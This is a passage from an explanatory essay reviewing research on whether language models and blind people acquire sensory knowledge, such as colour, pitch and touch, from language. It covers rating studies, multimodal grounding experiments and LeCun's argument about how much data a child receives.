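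The blind group's average rating for vision was 4.09 and the sighted group's was 4.36. The difference was not significant, though a modest one could easily go undetected in groups this small. For touch, the blind group's average was clearly higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.74 for the sighted group. The researchers had asked how "people" experience things because they assumed that blind participants would otherwise answer 0 for vision every time. The vision ratings therefore show that blind people know what others see, while the touch ratings suggest that their own experience also shapes their concepts.

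Touch can't detect colour, but a blind person might still understand colours by comparing them with things they can sense. John Locke wrote of a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* considers this possibility in light of a brain imaging experiment in which sighted and blind people judged how similar colours were. Brain activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted people, but in language-related regions in blind people. This is some evidence against the idea that blind people understand colours through comparisons with their other senses, although language regions could also hold colour knowledge that those senses helped them acquire.

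Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also tend to think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Language may pass on part of the association, and sight may strengthen it.

These studies make it hard to argue that colour knowledge requires light. But the participants, like the people born without arms who recognised arm movements, had plenty of other experience to draw on, so the studies can't show what a learner with no senses could get from the same words.

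### Asking models about seeing, hearing and tasting

Language models come closer to such a learner. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, another study from Bedny's group, LNU, Pernell and colleagues (2024) gave short written scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, sighted adults and adults blind from birth. Each scenario described someone trying to see or hear something, and the study asked how likely that person was to succeed. The thing might be next to the observer, across the street or a block away, and the observer might glance or stare.

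Blind and sighted people gave very similar answers, and both groups' answers correlated highly with those of the two models. GPT-4's estimates also changed with size, distance and duration much as people's did. But both models underestimated how well people can see and hear. The abstract doesn't give the correlations or the number of participants, so it supports only the general conclusion that text carries a good deal of quantitative information about the limits of perception, with some bias. Knowing when someone could see a dog is also different from knowing what the dog would look like.

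In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sensory qualities themselves. They gave the models written specifications of two stimuli, such as the codes for two colours, and asked for a rating of how similar the stimuli were. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten model ratings per pair and compared the averages with human data.

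| Domain | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Recordings of spoken consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, including salt, sugar and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because agreement between two halves of the human raters was only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The researchers collected the consonant and pitch data recently, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. The other four datasets were older and could have been in the training text.

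The codes make the colour result less impressive. Like lavender's code, the code for red, #FF0000, stands for three numbers, in this case 255, 0 and 0. A common orange is 255, 165, 0 and the purple in one of the prompts is 160, 32, 240. If we treat these as positions in space, red is 165 units from orange and about 260 from purple. Arithmetic alone therefore puts red closer to orange than to purple, as people do, and the model may have relied partly on the numbers.

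The pitch result is harder to explain by arithmetic. Similarity ratings generally fell as notes got further apart, but jumped at 12 semitones, an octave, where the higher note has twice the frequency of the lower one. Western listeners hear notes an octave apart as alike. Music textbooks explain this, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when asked for its reasons. Using such knowledge is fair if the question is what information text carries, but it means a model could give the right rating by knowing about listeners, without having anything that resembles what they hear.

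In a second task, GPT-4 named 330 colours using 15 colour names. Its agreement with 103 English speakers was 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.74 for people from an earlier laboratory study. "Turquoise" was GPT-4's most frequent answer for 46 of the colours, compared with 15 for people. In Russian, which has separate basic words for light and dark blue, GPT-4 divided the blues roughly as 51 Russian speakers did. It had learned a difference between English and Russian colour categories from text, though in less detail than people know it.

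### Rating thousands of words

The largest comparison covers many more kinds of words and finds a clearer weakness. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) took about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, for the same ratings. The GPT ratings date from May and June 2023.

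Seven of the 18 features, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, were not specifically about the senses or movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The models at first replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers instead asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, much as Speed and colleagues did with blind participants.

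Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with an individual person about as well as one person agreed with another. Counting each model and feature separately, this was true in 16 of 28 cases for the general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sense and movement cases. It agreed with people slightly better than they agreed with each other on sight and touch, but did much worse on hearing.

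The overall finding is therefore mostly about three weaker models. Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons why movement was hardest. People may not often write about which parts of the body they use, in which case text would contain less information about movement. Or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body, which could make them different in kind from other concepts. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

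### Did training on images help?

Xu and colleagues classed GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on text and images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text only. They used human ratings to measure how closely each feature was linked to vision. How easily a word brings an image to mind, for example, is closely linked to vision, while taste is hardly linked to it. GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features with a closer link to vision. The strength of the link accounted for about 70% of the variation in that improvement across features, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM.

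This pattern is suggestive, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colour than for pitch or taste, and they attributed the advantage to better training on text. Hauptman and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a text-only model, so researchers don't agree on whether its results show what a model can learn from text alone. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, did about as well as GPT-4. If so, images may not have been necessary for much of the improvement.

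### The 2026 results

A study of Chinese words suggests that word use carries more sensory information than the earlier models' ratings showed. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 378 native speakers of Mandarin on the same six senses and five parts of the body. They then trained a simple regression, in effect a probe, to predict these ratings from word representations learned only from language.

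The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 on average. Ratings from an earlier group of Chinese speakers, for the words both studies covered, also correlated with the new ones at about 0.62. The two figures cover different sets of words, but they suggest that a good part of what people agree about can be recovered from language. The predictions were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

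Wu, Conde and colleagues studied GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026). They tested whether words with similar sensory and movement profiles in people's ratings also had similar profiles in the model's ratings. The correlation was 0.19 at first and rose to 0.72 after further training on people's ratings. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35.

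The extra ratings gave the model information about people's experience, so the result doesn't test only what it had already learned. But the ratings gave it no new senses, and its answers improved even for things they didn't cover. Training on similar information in question-and-answer form helped much less, so part of the original weakness may have been in turning knowledge into numbers on a rating scale. Before the extra training, the model's ratings for vision correlated slightly negatively with people's (−0.08), even though GPT-4o-mini accepts images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pictures automatically fix visual knowledge.

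*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), the broadest of the recent studies, compares ratings with what comes to mind freely. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, sound and emotion, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

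The result was very different when the models freely listed properties or situations for 293 abstract nouns. The best correlation with people's answers was about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. The models produced more word associations than people did and fewer references to feelings or other inner states. A second experiment with different words and categories found a similar gap. Recoding some of the answers by hand barely changed the results.

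Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these features when asked but don't draw on them as people do. In two small Gemma models, some internal features matched people's sensory ratings better than the models' own answers did, which supports the first half of that conclusion. The second half is about how models tend to respond, which might reflect how companies train them to answer questions. A person who answered like a dictionary could still have sensory concepts. But if meaning consists partly in reviving past experience, as some psychologists think, then what comes to mind unprompted matters much more.

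The tests also differ on which sense is hardest. Taste and smell were worst in the Chinese study, while vision was worst for GPT-4o-mini. On a quiz in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), a small 2024 version of Llama 3.2 scored 82% on taste, close to people's 86%, but only 28% on visual symbols, compared with 93% for people. If some part of the sensory world were impossible to put into words, different tests should find the same gap. So far the gaps seem to depend a great deal on the model and on how researchers ask the question.

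### Telling a model to imagine seeing

A prompt can bring out sensory information that a model doesn't otherwise use. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) compared text-only models from the Qwen3 family with a network trained only on images and another trained only on sounds. They gave a language model captions and the image network the matching pictures, then checked whether the two grouped the same items together.

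For each caption i, they found the k captions whose vectors were most similar to its own, a set we can call N(i). They did the same for the matching picture in the image network, which gives N′(i). The alignment of the two networks over n items is the average share of neighbours in common:

Alignment = (1/n) × Σ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

If k is 10 and a caption shares three of its ten neighbours with its picture, that caption scores 0.3. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01.

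When a prompt told the largest model to imagine seeing what a caption described, and the model continued the text for 128 tokens, its vectors became more like the image network's and less like the sound network's. Telling it to imagine hearing had the opposite effect. One caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without the cue, the model wrote about where the dish came from, and the caption's neighbours included a Korean–Chinese cultural centre and a species of lizard. With the cue, it wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the neighbours were other foods.

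Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the alignment, so the improvement didn't come from visual vocabulary alone. Removing sensory words from the model's continuations also lowered alignment. The cue also raised the model's score from 64.8% to 67.1% on yes-or-no questions about pictures it knew only from captions.

The instruction to imagine seeing contains nothing about any particular picture, so the model must have drawn what it added from the caption and its training. The instruction therefore changed which information the model used and how the model arranged it. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that poor sensory ratings may understate what a model has learned. But the alignment is a match between two structures, so it faces Newman's difficulty and can't by itself make the model's states about food.

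### What models with pictures still miss

If the senses carried something that text couldn't, a model trained on both should have an obvious advantage. Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) tested such models in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, using an experiment designed for people. Participants read that a man hammered a nail into a wall, then see a picture of a nail and say whether the sentence mentioned that object. They tend to answer faster or more accurately if the pictured nail is horizontal, although the sentence didn't mention its direction. Many psychologists think this is because readers simulate the scene.

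Jones and colleagues mainly tested ImageBind, a 2023 network that places text, images, sounds and other data in one vector space. They checked whether each sentence was closer to the picture or sound that fitted it than to one that didn't.

| Implied feature | Example | Did ImageBind favour the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the sky or in a nest | Yes |
| Colour | Coffee with or without milk | Yes |
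| Orientation | A bat swung at a ball or held high | No |
| Size | A bottle in your fridge or at the end of a counter | No |
| Volume | A baby crying beside you or down the hall | No |

Three other image-and-text models also favoured the matching shape, but only one of them favoured the matching colour. The experiment used only 12 sets of colour items and 24 of orientation items, so it could have missed small effects. These networks are also far behind current ones. Still, the failures show that receiving pictures and sounds isn't enough to connect a sentence with everything it implies about how things look and sound.

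The models also couldn't fully account for how people responded. In another comparison, a network that processes words and images together predicted people's responses to shape better than one that processes them separately, though it was trained on far less data. So how a system combines its inputs can matter, as well as how much input it receives. The networks' states could still be about nails or eagles, since a person who failed to imagine the nail's direction could still be thinking about a nail.

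### How much data does a child get?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known argument about quantity in a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A large language model of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That gives

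16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

or about 50 times as much as the text. LeCun concluded that most of what people know about the world comes from observing and interacting with it, not from language. Training collections have grown since then. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, which would reduce the ratio to about 14.

Bytes are a poor measure of useful information, however. An uncompressed high-definition video takes up nearly 190 million bytes a second, but streaming services can send it at about 1 million with little visible loss, because each frame is so similar to the last. Text is much less repetitive, and its writers have picked out what they thought worth mentioning. LeCun's side can answer that repetition is helpful, because a network learns by finding what is predictable. That may be right, but then the value of visual input doesn't come from its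 number of bytes.

Comparing only words gives the opposite result. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that, presumably partly because they can see and touch what people are talking about. This supports the view that the senses make learning far more efficient. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system could, in the limit, piece together knowledge of several senses from language alone, but that this is an inefficient way to learn.

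Blind children are a problem for any argument based mainly on how much data the optic nerve carries. They miss nearly all the visual data in LeCun's estimate, though they still hear, touch and move. Hauptman and colleagues mention a blind girl called Kelli, whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described in 1985. At four, the age of the child in LeCun's calculation, she knew that physical objects have colours and that people can detect colours only by sight.
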